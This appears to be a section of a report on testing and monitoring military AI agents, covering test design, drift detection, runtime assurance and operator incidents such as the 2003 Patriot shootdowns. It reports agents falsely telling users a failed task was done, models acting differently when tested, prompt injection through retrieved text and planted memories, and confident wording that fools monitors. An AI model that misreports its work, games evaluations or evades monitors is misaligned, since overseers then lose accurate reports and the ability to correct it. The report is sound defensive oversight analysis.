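
Testers start by declaring a mission envelope, meaning the role, conditions and limits within which commanders will trust the system. For an aircraft, they can state it as a range of altitudes, speeds and weather. They can also use physics to predict where behaviour will change sharply, for example near the speed of sound. The Department of Defense points out in its AI guidebook that no comparable theory exists for most learned systems. Their weak spots can lie anywhere inside the envelope, so testing only its edges is not enough.

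Richard and colleagues suggest borrowing a method from developers of self-driving cars, who declare the types of road, weather and speed a car can handle and then draw test scenarios from that declaration. For a military planning agent, the declaration might read "drafts supply routes for one brigade, from English-language reports less than six hours old, with an officer approving each route". Each part gives testers a limit to check. Richard and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is imperfect, because a battlefield is harder to describe in advance than a road and an enemy will try to push the system outside its declared limits.

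Testers also need to test a system beyond its intended uses, because soldiers often find new uses for equipment. The Department of Defense gives the example of the GBU-12, a laser-guided bomb for fixed targets such as buildings, which crews learned to use against moving vehicles. Generative AI has a much wider range of possible new uses, so the AI guidebook suggests that testers may have to find out "which other tasks it is (or is not) reliable for".

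The autonomy guidebook advises testers to save money by running large batches of cheap tests first, then dropping the conditions in which the system clearly fails or easily succeeds, because repeating them teaches little. This makes sense for measuring performance. For a baseline, however, testers should keep the results of the clear failures and repeat a sample of those tests after every update, because a later success at the same task is the best evidence of a new ability.

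### Listing operating states and transitions

An operating state is a system's status at a given moment. An armed drone might have five: standby, searching, tracking, engaging and returning. A transition matrix is a table with a row for each state the drone can leave and a column for each state it can enter. Five states give 25 entries, including the five in which the drone stays in the same state. In the invented example below, "free" means the drone may make the change by itself, "order" means it needs an operator's command, and "never" means it must not make the change at all.

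| From | To standby | To searching | To tracking | To engaging | To returning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standby | Free | Order | Never | Never | Never |
| Searching | Never | Free | Free | Never | Free |
| Tracking | Never | Free | Free | Order | Free |
| Engaging | Never | Free | Free | Free | Free |
| Returning | Free | Order | Never | Never | Free |

The nine "never" entries take the most effort to test. If a drone did not jump from searching to engaging during ordinary trials, the trials may not have included the conditions that would cause it to. Testers have to try to provoke the jump, for instance by cutting the radio link, sending contradictory orders or feeding the drone false sensor readings.

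Suppose an update adds a sixth state, relaying, in which the drone passes a target's position to another drone. The matrix grows from 25 entries to 6 × 6 = 36, and the 11 new entries are untested: five ways into relaying, five ways out, and staying in it. In general, adding one state to a system with n states adds 2n + 1 entries.

A single new entry can undo an existing safeguard. The drone needs an order to go from tracking to engaging, but if the update lets it go from tracking to relaying and then from relaying to engaging without an order, it can bypass that requirement. Testers tried the other 25 entries only on the old software, so they should recheck a sample of them.

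The matrix records only single steps, but some faults depend on which state the system was in two or three steps earlier. The number of possible sequences grows quickly with the number of states. Five states allow 125 sequences of three states, and six allow 216. The method also needs a short list of states, and an agent that invents its own plans does not have one.

### Recording tools and permissions

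For an agent, the closest equivalent is a list of its tools. For each tool, the testers record what the agent can read, change or send, whose account it uses, and which actions need a person's approval. They also record the model version, the standing instructions, the settings and the initial contents of the agent's memory. Without these details, nobody can later reconstruct the system that passed testing.

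An AI system's permissions are often a better guide to what it can do than its job description. An agent that drafts supply routes may also have an account that can send messages to units. It could use that account to send something that looks like an order, even if no commander decided to give it that authority. A tester who reads only the job description would have no reason to check for this.

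Even a short list of tools allows many sequences of actions. An agent with 12 tools can make 1,728 different sequences of three tool calls. Nobody will test them all, but testers can mark the few tools that have serious effects, such as sending a message or changing a target list, and concentrate on the sequences that end with one of those tools.

Developers supply part of this record in a model card, a short document on what a model is for, how it performs and where it is known to fall short. The Pentagon's manual requires programmes to include model cards in their test strategies. The card is a good starting point, but it mainly covers intended uses, so testers still have to add any other uses they tried and the results.

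### Choosing test cases

Suppose ten factors affect how well a drone recognises vehicles, including light, weather, terrain, altitude and camouflage, and that each has four levels. Weather, for instance, can be clear, rainy, foggy or snowy. That gives 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576, combinations. At ten minutes per test, trying each one once would take about 20 years of continuous work. The Department of Defense estimates that a real autonomous system could easily face billions to trillions of combinations.

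Pairwise testing greatly reduces the number of tests. Testers choose cases so that every level of each factor appears at least once with every level of every other factor. Fog, for example, appears with each type of terrain and each altitude. Ten factors with four levels each form 45 pairs, and each pair has 16 combinations of levels, which makes 720 combinations in all. Each test covers 45 of them, so at least 16 tests are needed, and a few dozen are enough in practice.

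However, the same ten factors have 7,680 three-way combinations, and a set of 30 tests can cover at most 3,600 of them, less than half. If the drone mistakes a bus for a missile launcher only in fog, at low altitude and over sand, the testers may never see the error. Pairwise testing also misses faults that depend on the order of events or on factors that nobody listed. The autonomy guidebook gives the hypothetical example of a vehicle whose vision software has learned to stop for a certain shade of red instead of for stop signs. Testers who had not listed colour as a factor could cover every pair and still miss this fault.

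Pairwise testing works well if most faults involve only one or two factors, but Richard and colleagues point out that nobody has validated this premise for agents. The Pentagon's manual lists combinatorial testing, which includes pairwise testing, among the advanced methods that testers can use. In its AI guidebook, however, the department cautions that such designs may be insufficient for learned models, because small changes in input can produce large changes in output. For example, a system that performs well at one kilometre and at two may still perform badly at one and a half.

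Testers therefore need a second method to look for the worst case. In search-based testing, a program uses the result of each test to choose the next one, moving towards conditions in which the system performs badly. Simulators make this practical because they can run far more cases than a test range can. The Department of Defense recommends checking the most informative simulated results with live trials. When live and simulated results differ, the usual cause is a flaw in the simulator, which testers must fix before they trust its other results.

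### What a run of clean trials proves

Once they have chosen the cases, testers have to decide how often to repeat them. A simple formula called the rule of three tells them what a run without failures is worth. If a system fails with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent, the probability of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean run is the one that makes this probability 5%:

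(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the 95% upper confidence bound is p ≈ 3/n.

| Trials without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures this allows in 10,000 uses |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | about 10% | 1,000 |
| 300 | about 1% | 100 |
| 3,000 | about 0.1% | 10 |
| 30,000 | about 0.01% | 1 |

So 300 clean trials still allow a failure rate of 1%, or 100 failures in 10,000 uses. The true rate may be much lower, or even zero, but 300 trials cannot show that. Pairwise testing is also weak when a system's behaviour varies from run to run, because a set of a few dozen tests may include a given pair of conditions only once or twice. The approximate formula is inaccurate at such small numbers, but the exact calculation for a single clean trial gives an upper bound of 95% on the failure rate, which is almost no information.

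The rule holds only if the trials are independent and resemble real use. Replaying 30 scenarios ten times each gives 300 trials, but if the outcome depends mostly on the scenario, the evidence is closer to 30 trials' worth and the bound is nearer 10%. A low average failure rate also offers little protection against an enemy who learns which situation makes the system fail and keeps creating that situation.

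The same arithmetic applies to abilities. If a model fails at a task 20 times in a row, its success rate could still be as high as 14%, so testers can't conclude that it is unable to do the task. Even at a 1% success rate, a thousand analysts who each tried once a day would see about ten successes a day.

### Eight assumptions that agents weaken

These methods were developed for systems that change little between the test range and the field. Richard and colleagues examined how well the methods suit agents in military command and control. They drew 240 test practices from 26 public documents, counting a practice only if the document made clear what testers examine, at what stage and against what criterion. They then identified the assumptions about the system that each practice depends on. They also interviewed about a dozen people from military testing, procurement, AI evaluation and policy,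 chosen through personal contacts.

They arrived at eight assumptions and argue that agents weaken every one.

| What established methods assume | Why an agent weakens it |
|---|---|
| Testers can sort behaviour into classes and sample each class | The agent builds new actions by combining its tools |
| Testers know the inputs in advance | The agent decides what to look up |
| The set of connected systems is fixed | New tools and agents can join after fielding |
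| Repeated trials are independent and come from a stable process | Early differences carry forward through later steps, and memory can link one run to the next |
| Results stay valid until someone declares a change | Memory alters behaviour without a new version |
| The objective stays the same | The agent sets its own intermediate goals and reorders priorities |
| Parts behave in the whole as they did alone | Each agent works from text that another agent has just written |
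| An operator can follow events and step in | The agent may produce decisions faster than a person can check them |

The rule of three assumes that trials are independent, so if an agent remembers earlier runs, 300 runs in a row may give much less evidence than 300 independent trials. Testers can wipe the memory before each run, but then they are measuring an agent without the memory it will have in service. As a compromise, they can save copies of the memory after a day, a week and a month of exercises and start a separate batch of trials from each copy.

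Richard and colleagues conclude that the public record does not support broad claims about how such a system will behave. They propose ten narrower claims that testers could support as methods mature. Some concern tracing and correcting changes while the system is in service, or the behaviour of groups of agents, but four matter most before fielding.

The simplest claim is that the agent is fit for one stated role in one stated context, its mission envelope. Another is that testers can recognise a bad plan even when the final answer looks acceptable, which requires them to examine the whole trajectory. People read such records slowly, so developers increasingly use a second language model as a judge. The evidence that these judges are reliable is weak so far. Richard and colleagues cite a 2025 benchmark by Lù and colleagues in which no judge did well on all types of task. They also cite 2026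 work by Khalifa and colleagues, who rewrote agents' stated reasoning while leaving their actions unchanged and raised the judges' false-positive rates by up to 90%. Testers can use a judge to help choose which runs to read, but they should not use it to certify a system.

Another claim is that software checks high-consequence actions against written rules before they take effect. For example, a checker could block any message to a combat unit unless an officer has approved it. This works for rules that a programmer can state exactly, but not for instructions such as "follow the commander's intent."

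Fourth, testers need to know how much the agent's behaviour varies when nothing has changed. They run the same task many times with the same model, tools and starting memory, and record the spread of results. A later difference is evidence of a real change only if it exceeds that spread. Suppose an agent completes 60% of its tasks before an update and 68% afterwards. The rise could easily be chance if each figure comes from 50 runs, but probably is not if each comes from 500. Developers often neglect this check. Kaliyev and Maryanskyy examined ten recent designs for coordinating agents in 2026 and found that the effects reported for seven of them were smaller than the ordinary variation between runs.

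Richard and colleagues state most of the review's limits themselves. They ran no trials and mostly inferred the eight weaknesses from descriptions of agents and test methods. They used public documents, so classified programmes may already have solved some of the problems, and working testers may do more than formal documents show. Many of the proposed remedies come from preprints, and nobody has validated them in command and control. The review also barely assesses the operator's ability to supervise.

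The memory experiment by Dabas and colleagues shows that an agent can change without a new version, but not how often this happens in military systems or how large the effect is there. A programme can use the eight assumptions as a checklist for its own agent, but it has to take the measurements itself.

### Finding the best a system can do

All these methods can set the baseline too low if the testers prompt the system poorly. Capability elicitation is the search for a model's best performance on a task. A tester starts with a plain request, then rewrites it, adds worked examples, gives the model suitable tools and allows several attempts. If the vendor permits, the tester can also train the model further on the task. At each stage the tester records the score and the effort it took.

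Without thorough testing before fielding, an old ability can look like a new one. Suppose testers ask a model to find flaws in a program and it succeeds 5% of the time, so they record the ability as negligible. Six months later, an analyst connects the same model to a tool for running code, and it succeeds 40% of the time. Investigators may then spend weeks looking for an update or an intrusion that never happened. Meanwhile, the organisation has been giving the model access suited to a much weaker system.

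Even developers can underestimate their own models. The Department of Defense notes in its AI guidebook that ChatGPT's ability to write computer programs somewhat surprised its developers. Performance also depends on the framework, the software that connects and coordinates agents. Richard and colleagues cite two 2026 studies, by Emde and colleagues and by Orogat and Rostam, which found that the choice of framework affected performance about as much as the choice of model. A test in one framework can therefore badly underestimate what the same model will do in another.

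The hint experiments by van Adrichem and colleagues support the same conclusion, but they are weaker evidence here because a soldier with a new problem would not have part of the solution to start from.

Repeated attempts also make success more likely. A model that succeeds 2% of the time has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent attempts. This matters a lot when success is easy to recognise, as with a program that either breaks into a computer or does not. It matters much less for an intelligence estimate, because the analyst cannot tell which of the 100 answers is right.

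Elicitation can exaggerate what a system will do in ordinary hands, since few staff officers will spend a week refining a request. Testers should therefore record both what typical users achieve with normal training and the best result that specialists could obtain. The typical result helps commanders plan and gives later monitoring a baseline. The specialists' result is the better guide to what access the system should have and to whether an ability that turns up later is really new.

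Elicitation can show that a model has an ability, but it cannot prove that the model lacks one. A better prompt or a new tool may later improve an unchanged model's results. Some models also behave differently when they detect that they are being tested, so a low score may understate what they can do.

Testers cannot search for every ability. They have a month or less before each new model arrives, so they have to begin with abilities that would change what the system is allowed to do, such as breaking into networks, identifying people or choosing targets. The vendor's own results can save time, but a vendor has seldom tried its model with a military's tools and data. The record should also include how much effort testers put into each task the model failed. If the model later succeeds at one of those tasks, an investigator will interpret the change differently depending on whether the baseline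 reads "failed 20 plain requests" or "failed after 40 hours of specialist work with tools and further training".

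## Monitoring a system in service

Detecting changes in a fielded system requires measuring it continually in use and comparing the results with its baseline. Engineers have much more experience measuring a model's inputs and error rate than tracking an agent's actions. Richard and colleagues found that monitoring schemes in healthcare, finance and industry mostly track input data, the model's confidence and, after a delay, its performance. An unexpected capability or an unassigned goal is more likely to show in the steps an agent takes, and the methods for monitoring those steps are the newest.

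### Inputs, confidence and errors

Input monitoring compares what a system receives now with what testers gave it. Suppose testers tried a drone's vehicle-recognition software on daylight video of deserts and farmland. A program can measure simple properties of each new frame, such as brightness and contrast, and raise an alarm when they differ too much from those of the test video. Nobody has to label the vehicles in the new video first, so the program works from the first day in a new theatre. It could detect a move to snow-covered ground, a dirty lens or a replacement camera before anyone noticed the software making mistakes.

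Staff learn from such an alarm that conditions have changed, but not whether the software still works in them. Snow, for example, may not affect its performance. The monitor also misses any change in the system that doesn't alter the inputs, and users often discover new abilities by accident while using ordinary inputs.

Agents weaken input monitoring further because they choose many of their own inputs. The watch-keeping agent in Richard and colleagues' naval scenario, for example, decides which platforms to query about gaps in its picture. If it starts consulting different sensors, the monitor detects a shift, but the cause could be a change in the traffic at sea or in the agent itself. Retrieved text can also contain instructions that the agent then follows. Checks on format and permitted values do not stop such instructions, because a malicious paragraph can be well formed.

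Many models attach a probability to each answer, and a fall in average confidence is a warning sign that takes little effort to track. It fails when a model is confidently wrong, which can easily happen with objects unlike anything in its training data. The error rate is a better measure, but someone has to establish the right answers first. Unlike a bank, which eventually learns which of its loans went bad, a headquarters may never learn whether a building its software marked as an ammunition depot was one.

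A unit that calculates its error rate from its agents' own reports will probably get a figure that is too low. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) compared agents' claims with the state of the database afterwards in 9,876 simulated customer-service tasks, using eight families of models. The agents failed 1,730 times, and in 36% of those failures they told the customer that the job was done. The share ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for a version of Qwen3 that reasons at length before answering. It was 3% in the telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the result independently, but the study had one setting of that type, so something else about it may explain the low figure.

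Language-model judges are little help in detecting false successes. Advani tested five judges with five styles of prompt and measured how often each rated a randomly chosen false success as more suspicious than a real success. Guessing would score 0.5, and the best judge scored 0.64. The judges treated confident closing words as evidence that the work was complete. Advani also trained a much simpler program on labelled examples to weigh single words and pairs of words, and it scored 0.83 on tasks outside its training data. When each method flagged the most suspicious 10% of runs, the simple program found 72% of the false successes and the best judge found 13%.

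The simple program's performance depends heavily on the subject it was trained on. When Advani trained it on airline tasks and tested it on retail ones, or the reverse, the score fell to about 0.69. Adding 50 to 100 labelled examples of each outcome from the new field raised the score to between 0.79 and 0.83. A military could collect such examples in exercises, where umpires know what happened.

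### Limits and automatic takeover

A monitor can also record how close a system comes to the edge of its mission envelope. This might be a drone's distance from a boundary or its remaining fuel, or the number of times a rule blocked a planning agent's actions. A rise in near misses is a warning before anything has gone wrong.

Monitoring works best for physical limits, which engineers can state as numbers and often predict. *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (2025) describes a monitor that warns test pilots when a manoeuvre is likely to break a safety limit. Test pilots fly aggressive manoeuvres in aircraft that engineers only partly understand, so the researchers set the warnings using flights simulated beforehand. The monitor therefore doesn't need to run simulations in the air. Its warnings become less reliable the more the real flights differ from the simulated ones.

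Under runtime assurance, the monitor transfers control to a verified backup controller when the system approaches a limit. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) explains the best-known form of this design, called Simplex. A learned controller runs the machine as long as the monitor finds that the safety conditions hold. The backup can be less skilled than the learned controller because it only has to keep the machine safe or make it safe again, and its simplicity lets engineers verify it. Automatic ground collision avoidance on fighter jets follows the same principle. When the system predicts that the aircraft will hit the ground, it rolls the wings level and pulls up, which can save a pilot who has lost consciousness.

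A sudden switch of control is disruptive and can end a task that was going well. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tested a more gradual switch on the X-62 VISTA, a modified F-16 fighter, at Edwards Air Force Base in September 2024. Their program, Guardrails, continually calculates what would happen if the aircraft began a level 180-degree turn at that moment. As long as the turn would leave plenty of room, the pilot keeps full control. As the margin shrinks, the program mixes more and more of the turn into the pilot's commands.

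The pilot tried to break the limits, which included an altitude floor of 18,700 feet, a ceiling of 22,700 feet, an invisible fence and a maximum load of 4 g. Over five flights, Guardrails completed all 14 test points. The aircraft stayed within the altitude limits and the fence, but it exceeded the load limit by fractions of a g because the real controls respond in a more complicated way than the program's model of them. When the pilot kept pushing against an altitude limit, the aircraft bobbed gently.

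Fourteen successes in a row are compatible with a failure rate of up to 19%, by the exact version of the rule of three. The stronger argument for Guardrails is its mathematical guarantee, but this assumes an accurate model of the aircraft. A human flew in every test, although Singletary and colleagues designed the program to supervise AI pilots too. A human pilot trying to break the rules is a reasonable substitute for a misbehaving controller, but an AI pilot might find sequences of commands that a human would not.

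Runtime assurance is attractive as a guard against unexpected capabilities because it does not depend on recognising them. A drone with a new ability still cannot leave its fence. However, runtime assurance enforces only the limits that somebody wrote down. In some of the flights, the jet lost speed rapidly, which no limit covered, and the researchers suggest adding limits on its pitch and its angle to the airflow. A planning agent also has no safe fallback equivalent to the jet's level turn. A rule can block the agent's message to a combat unit, but blocking it is also unsafe if the unit needs the message.

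### Following an agent's steps and tools

A trajectory monitor reads an agent's steps as the agent takes them. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (*TrajAD*, 2026) trained one to find task failures, wasted steps such as loops, and agents that carry on when the task is impossible or already finished. The researchers took correct runs, inserted an error at a known step and had a language model continue from there. General-purpose models were poor at detecting the altered runs and even worse at locating the error. A small model trained for the job did better at both.

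Liu and colleagues' monitor checks an agent's run at regular intervals and can send the agent back to the step before an error. This is useful while a plan is still a draft, but nobody can take back an order that a brigade has already carried out. The method also does little to detect new abilities, because the monitor was trained on types of error that the researchers had chosen. An agent that used an unexpected skill well might finish its task quickly and correctly, with nothing in its run resembling those errors.

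A monitor could look for new skills by flagging combinations of tools that never appeared in testing. Suppose a logistics agent has always read stock levels and then drafted a route. One day it reads a personnel file, runs a piece of code and sends a message. Each tool is approved, but the combination is new and worth reviewing. This monitor needs only the log of tool calls, but it would miss a new skill that required no new combination.

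Results for such monitors vary widely. Richard and colleagues cite 2025 work by Shukla in which monitors that adjust to an agent's recent behaviour detected goal drift, safety violations and two other problems faster than fixed thresholds did. They also cite MI9, a 2025 framework that statistically measures how far an agent's current pattern of tool use differs from its earlier pattern. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (2026) reviews attack detectors and reports that one of them wrongly flagged 66.7% of harmless activity. Another, MindGuard, detected poisoned tools with an average precision of 94% to 99%, but it needs access to the model's internals, which a military that rents a closed model from a vendor may not have.

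### When memory changes the agent

A log of which tools an agent called can look normal even when the agent has changed how it uses them. Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, gave eight models 105 invented professional tasks along with unrelated memories about the user's private life. In one example, an agent with a memory that the user skims novels chose a "quick" check instead of a "comprehensive" one before merging a large product catalogue. With such memories, the models shifted between 38% and 83% of the critical settings towards worse values, compared with 5% to 12% with neutral memories.

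These are worst-case figures, because the researchers refined the scenarios to produce as much drift as possible. Some of the drift also came from words shared by the memory and the tool settings. When the researchers moved the memories to other tasks to remove this overlap, Gemini 3.1 Pro kept 85% of its drift but GPT-5.4 kept only 41%. Still, the agents called the right tool each time, so a monitor that counts tool calls without checking their settings would have missed the drift.

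The watch-keeping agent hands over guesses and sightings without marking which is which, so the same thing could happen at sea with no change to the software. Suppose that at four in the morning the agent guesses from a contact's slow speed that it is a fishing boat. At eight, it tells the officer taking over that the contact is a fishing boat, without saying that this is a guess. By noon the agent has stopped using sensor time on the contact, and when a second slow contact appears nearby, it labels that one a fishing boat too.

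The navy could watch for this by recording how many contacts the agent identifies without a new sensor check, and the age of the last real sighting that supports each label. Both measures require the agent's software to tag every memory with its source when saving it. Richard and colleagues report that developers seldom do this.

Another method is to keep a frozen twin, a copy of the agent with the software and memory it had when it was approved. Staff periodically give the twin a sample of the live inputs and compare its answers with those of the agent in service. A difference larger than the agent's normal variation points to something the agent's memory has added since approval. Because the twin's memory lacks recent events, such as a destroyer to the north turning west an hour ago, somebody still has to decide which differences reflect new knowledge and which are mistakes.

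*Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) defines memory drift as the gradual departure of an agent's stored knowledge from the truth. It distinguishes the loss of good working methods from goal drift, in which accumulated biases move the agent away from its original instructions. To measure memory drift, it compares the memory with a correct reference record. Nobody has such a record during a patrol, but the organisers of an exercise know where every ship is. Holding an exercise at the end of each month, without clearing the agent's memory, would show how inaccurate that memory has become.

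Undoing a recent change may not restore the earlier behaviour. *Layered Mutability* (2026) reports a run in which the researchers restored an agent's original instructions but left 50 items in its memory. The agent's answers remained nearly as different from its original ones as they had been before the instructions were restored. The memory may have been responsible, but the paper offers another possible explanation, that almost any change in the text a model receives can alter the wording of its answers.

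It is also hard to tell which memory matters just by reading them. *DriftGuard* (Pan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an airline-booking agent that retrieves five memories. One looks suspicious but is harmless. Another looks like routine information but causes the agent to send the customer's payment details to an attacker. To find the memory responsible, an investigator has to neutralise each in turn and rerun the rest of the task, which means five reruns in this case. That is too slow for live use, so Pan and colleagues do the reruns in advance and use them to train a small model that estimates each memory's risk before the agent acts. Their work concerns planted or misleading memories. No attacker planted the watch-keeper's mistaken guess, so a military would also need training examples of that type.

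Monitoring messages between agents is the least developed area. An error can seem more credible as it passes from one agent to the next, and Richard and colleagues report that whether it grows or fades depends more on how the agents are connected than on the error itself. A record of who sent each claim and what evidence came with it would let staff see, for example, that three agents giving the same identity for a ship all relied on one guess. If the agents share a memory, they may all change together, and comparing them will not reveal the change.

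### Telling a change from ordinary variation

Agents behave somewhat differently from run to run, so one odd result means little. The cumulative sum, or cusum, is a standard way to detect a small but lasting shift in a measurement that varies. Suppose the navy counts how many contacts the watch-keeping agent identifies on each watch without a new sensor check. The method keeps a running total:

S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + x(t) − m − k)

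Here t is the number of the watch, x(t) is the count on that watch, and S(t) is the running total after it, which starts at zero. The average count in the baseline is m. The method subtracts an allowance k on every watch so that ordinary variation does not build up. Taking the larger of zero and the new total keeps S from going negative, so a long run of low counts cannot hide a later rise. The monitor raises an alarm when S(t) exceeds the threshold h.

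In this invented series, the baseline average is 40 and the standard deviation, the usual spread around the average, is 4. The navy sets k at 2, half a standard deviation, and h at 20, five standard deviations. Each watch therefore adds x − 42 to the total. From watch 5 onwards, the agent's true average is 44, one standard deviation above the baseline.

| Watch | Count x | x − 42 | Running total S |
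|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38 | −4 | 0 |
| 2 | 43 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 41 | −1 | 0 |
| 4 | 39 | −3 | 0 |
| 5 | 45 | 3 | 3 |
| 6 | 42 | 0 | 3 |
| 7 | 47 | 5 | 8 |
| 8 | 41 | −1 | 7 |
| 9 | 46 | 4 | 11 |
| 10 | 44 | 2 | 13 |
| 11 | 43 | 1 | 14 |
| 12 | 48 | 6 | 20 |
| 13 | 45 | 3 | 23 (alarm) |

The alarm sounds on the ninth watch after the change. The highest count, 48, is only two standard deviations above the baseline, so a simple alarm set at three would not have sounded. The total also suggests when the change began, because it was last at zero after watch 4.

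The SAS Institute's *XCHART Statement* (1999) lists an average of 10.38 observations for a cusum with these settings to catch a shift of one standard deviation. By published figures, a single total like the one above gives a false alarm about once every 931 observations when nothing has changed. The more familiar figure of 465 applies to two totals used together, one for rises and one for falls. With six watches a day, the navy would catch the shift in under two days on average, and two totals would give a false alarm about every 11 weeks.

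According to the textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a simple three-deviation alarm needs about 44 observations to catch a shift of one standard deviation, while a cusum needs 10.4. For a shift of three standard deviations, the simple alarm is slightly faster, at 2.0 observations against 2.6, so it makes sense to run both. In the days after a restart or an update, the cusum's totals can usefully start at half the alarm threshold, h, instead of zero. The chapter reports that this shortens the average time to catch a one-deviation shift to 6.35 observations, while the average gap between false alarms falls only from 465 observations to 430.

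These figures assume that the observations are independent and that the baseline is correct. If the agent has a memory, the observations are not fully independent, because a guess on one watch affects the count on the next, and runs of high counts will set off more false alarms than the table shows. The staff also have to keep m fixed. If they recalculate it every month from recent watches, slow drift becomes part of the baseline and the alarm may never sound. A crowded strait raises the count even if the agent has not changed, so the navy should compare watches with similar traffic.

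### Why most alarms are false

Suppose an organisation's agents carry out 10,000 tasks a day, and one of these is anomalous. A monitor that catches 99% of anomalous tasks and wrongly flags 1% of normal ones will usually catch the anomalous task, but it will also flag about 100 normal tasks a day, so only about one alarm in a hundred is real.

The same monitor would look excellent in a typical laboratory test. Liu and colleagues built their data set so that exactly half of the runs were anomalous, and on such a set 99% of this monitor's alarms would be correct. Its error rates are the same in service, but anomalies are much rarer there, so a smaller share of its alarms is correct. A buyer therefore needs to know how often a monitor flags normal work and how common anomalies were in the test.

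In Advani's results, about 7% of the runs the detector had to sort were false successes. At the setting that found 72% of them, half of its alarms were correct, so it wrongly flagged about 5% of the good runs. With one anomaly in 10,000 tasks a day, the same rates would produce about 540 false alarms a day, and the detector would miss the anomaly more than a quarter of the time.

A second stage of review reduces the load. Suppose a slower, more careful check examines only the tasks the monitor has flagged, and that it recognises 90% of the real anomalies among them and wrongly confirms 5% of the false alarms.

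| | Real anomalies flagged per day | False alarms per day | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor alone | 0.99 | 100 | 1% |
| Monitor and second stage | 0.89 | 5 | 15% |

At ten minutes per alarm, an analyst would need almost 17 hours to review the first set and less than an hour to review the second. However, the two stages together catch 89% of the anomalies instead of 99%. The organisation can catch some of the missed anomalies by lowering the monitor's threshold, but this adds work for the second stage.

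The calculation assumes that the second stage makes different mistakes from the first. If both read the same log and rely on the same confident wording, the second will confirm many of the first one's errors. A language model that only rereads the agent's report would therefore be a poor second stage, given how badly the judges did in Advani's tests. Advani recommends using a lightweight detector to choose which runs to examine and, where the stakes are high, checking the agent's claims against the state of the system it worked on. If an agent reports that it moved a fuel convoy, the second stage should look up the convoy's position.

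A monitor used without a second stage would have to wrongly flag no more than about one normal task in 10,000 to keep false alarms from outnumbering real ones. By the rule of three, testers would need to run it on 30,000 normal tasks without a false alarm to show that it was that accurate.

### What makes military monitoring harder

Large companies that run AI services can usually log every request and send the logs to one place, but a ship or a forward headquarters often cannot. Suppose each of the 10,000 daily tasks leaves a record of 50 kilobytes. Sending one day's records over a link that carries 10 kilobits a second would take more than four and a half days, even if the link carried nothing else. The unit therefore has to run its monitors locally and send only summaries, such as running totals and a few of the most suspicious records. Simple detectors suit local monitoring because they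 are fast. Advani's took about a thousandth of a second per run on an ordinary processor, compared with about four seconds for a language model acting as judge.

When an enemy completely jams a drone's link, no one outside can see an alarm, and the only safeguards left are the limits and backup controller on board. If the drone is lost, its log may be lost too. Analysts then study the drones that came back, and if a malfunction makes a loss more likely, those drones will make the fleet look better than it is.

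On classified networks, the knowledge needed to interpret an alarm is divided between the vendor and the military unit using the model. The vendor knows how the model behaves for other customers and can examine its internal workings, but most of its engineers are not allowed to read the military's logs. The unit can read the logs but often cannot look inside the model. A few vendor engineers with security clearances could help with individual cases, though probably not with thousands of alarms. Information passes more easily from the vendor to the military. When the vendor or its civilian customers discover a new ability, the vendor can tell the military, which can search its records for signs of it.

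Many military tasks are also too rare to provide a good baseline. If staff estimate the normal average from only 16 missions, chance will typically make it wrong by about a quarter of a standard deviation. If the estimate is too low by that amount, every normal mission scores slightly too high on the cusum. In the SAS table, the average gap between false alarms then falls from 931 observations to 142. Exercises can add data if the agent works with the same tools, memory and pace as on operations.

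An enemy may also try to influence the monitor. In a small test, Advani rewrote the closing messages of agents that had admitted failure so that the messages sounded confident. This changed the verdicts of both the detectors and the judges in roughly 20% to 25% of cases. An enemy who can plant text where an agent will read it might affect the agent's reports in a similar way. If the enemy learns that a unit switches off its agent after every alarm, it can also try to cause alarms.

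## What operators notice and miss: the record of military incidents

When monitoring software raises an alarm, or fails to, a person still has to decide whether something is wrong. Accident investigations are the best public evidence of how well people do this. The important facts in each case are what the system did, who noticed, how long they had, how they responded and what the inquiry found. Most of the well-documented cases are decades old and involve weapons that followed fixed rules, so we can learn more from them about operators than about modern AI.

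### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot is a US Army system that tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and fires at those it classifies as threats. In semi-automatic mode an operator must authorize each shot, while in automatic mode the system fires unless an operator stops it.

Early on 23 March 2003, a British Tornado bomber was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The Patriot crew sent an electronic query that friendly aircraft should answer automatically, but got no reply. They had about a minute to decide, did not recognise the mistake, and fired, killing both airmen. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado if the crew had waited, because the aircraft's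 flight path was changing.

The British board of inquiry found many contributing causes. The Army had programmed the computer with the characteristics of anti-radiation missiles worldwide, so the description was broad enough to fit a descending Tornado. The aircraft's identification equipment had probably lost power without triggering a cockpit warning. The battery had not loaded the codes for a second, unencrypted identification signal. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had little idea what else was flying.

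Commanders then wanted a second look before any launch, so they put the launchers on standby but left the system in automatic mode, according to *Patriot Wars* (2017) by Hawley, an Army psychologist with more than 35 years' experience of air defence systems. Some days later, radar interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready, meaning only that they should prepare. The new safeguard depended on that officer remembering which mode the batteries were in. They were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor's seeker looked for a ballistic missile, found a US Navy F-18 instead and destroyed it, killing the pilot.

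An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer for not aborting the missile in flight. Hawley thought this unfair because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. The Air Force barred the batteries from firing without its permission, even in self-defence, and they launched no more missiles in that war.

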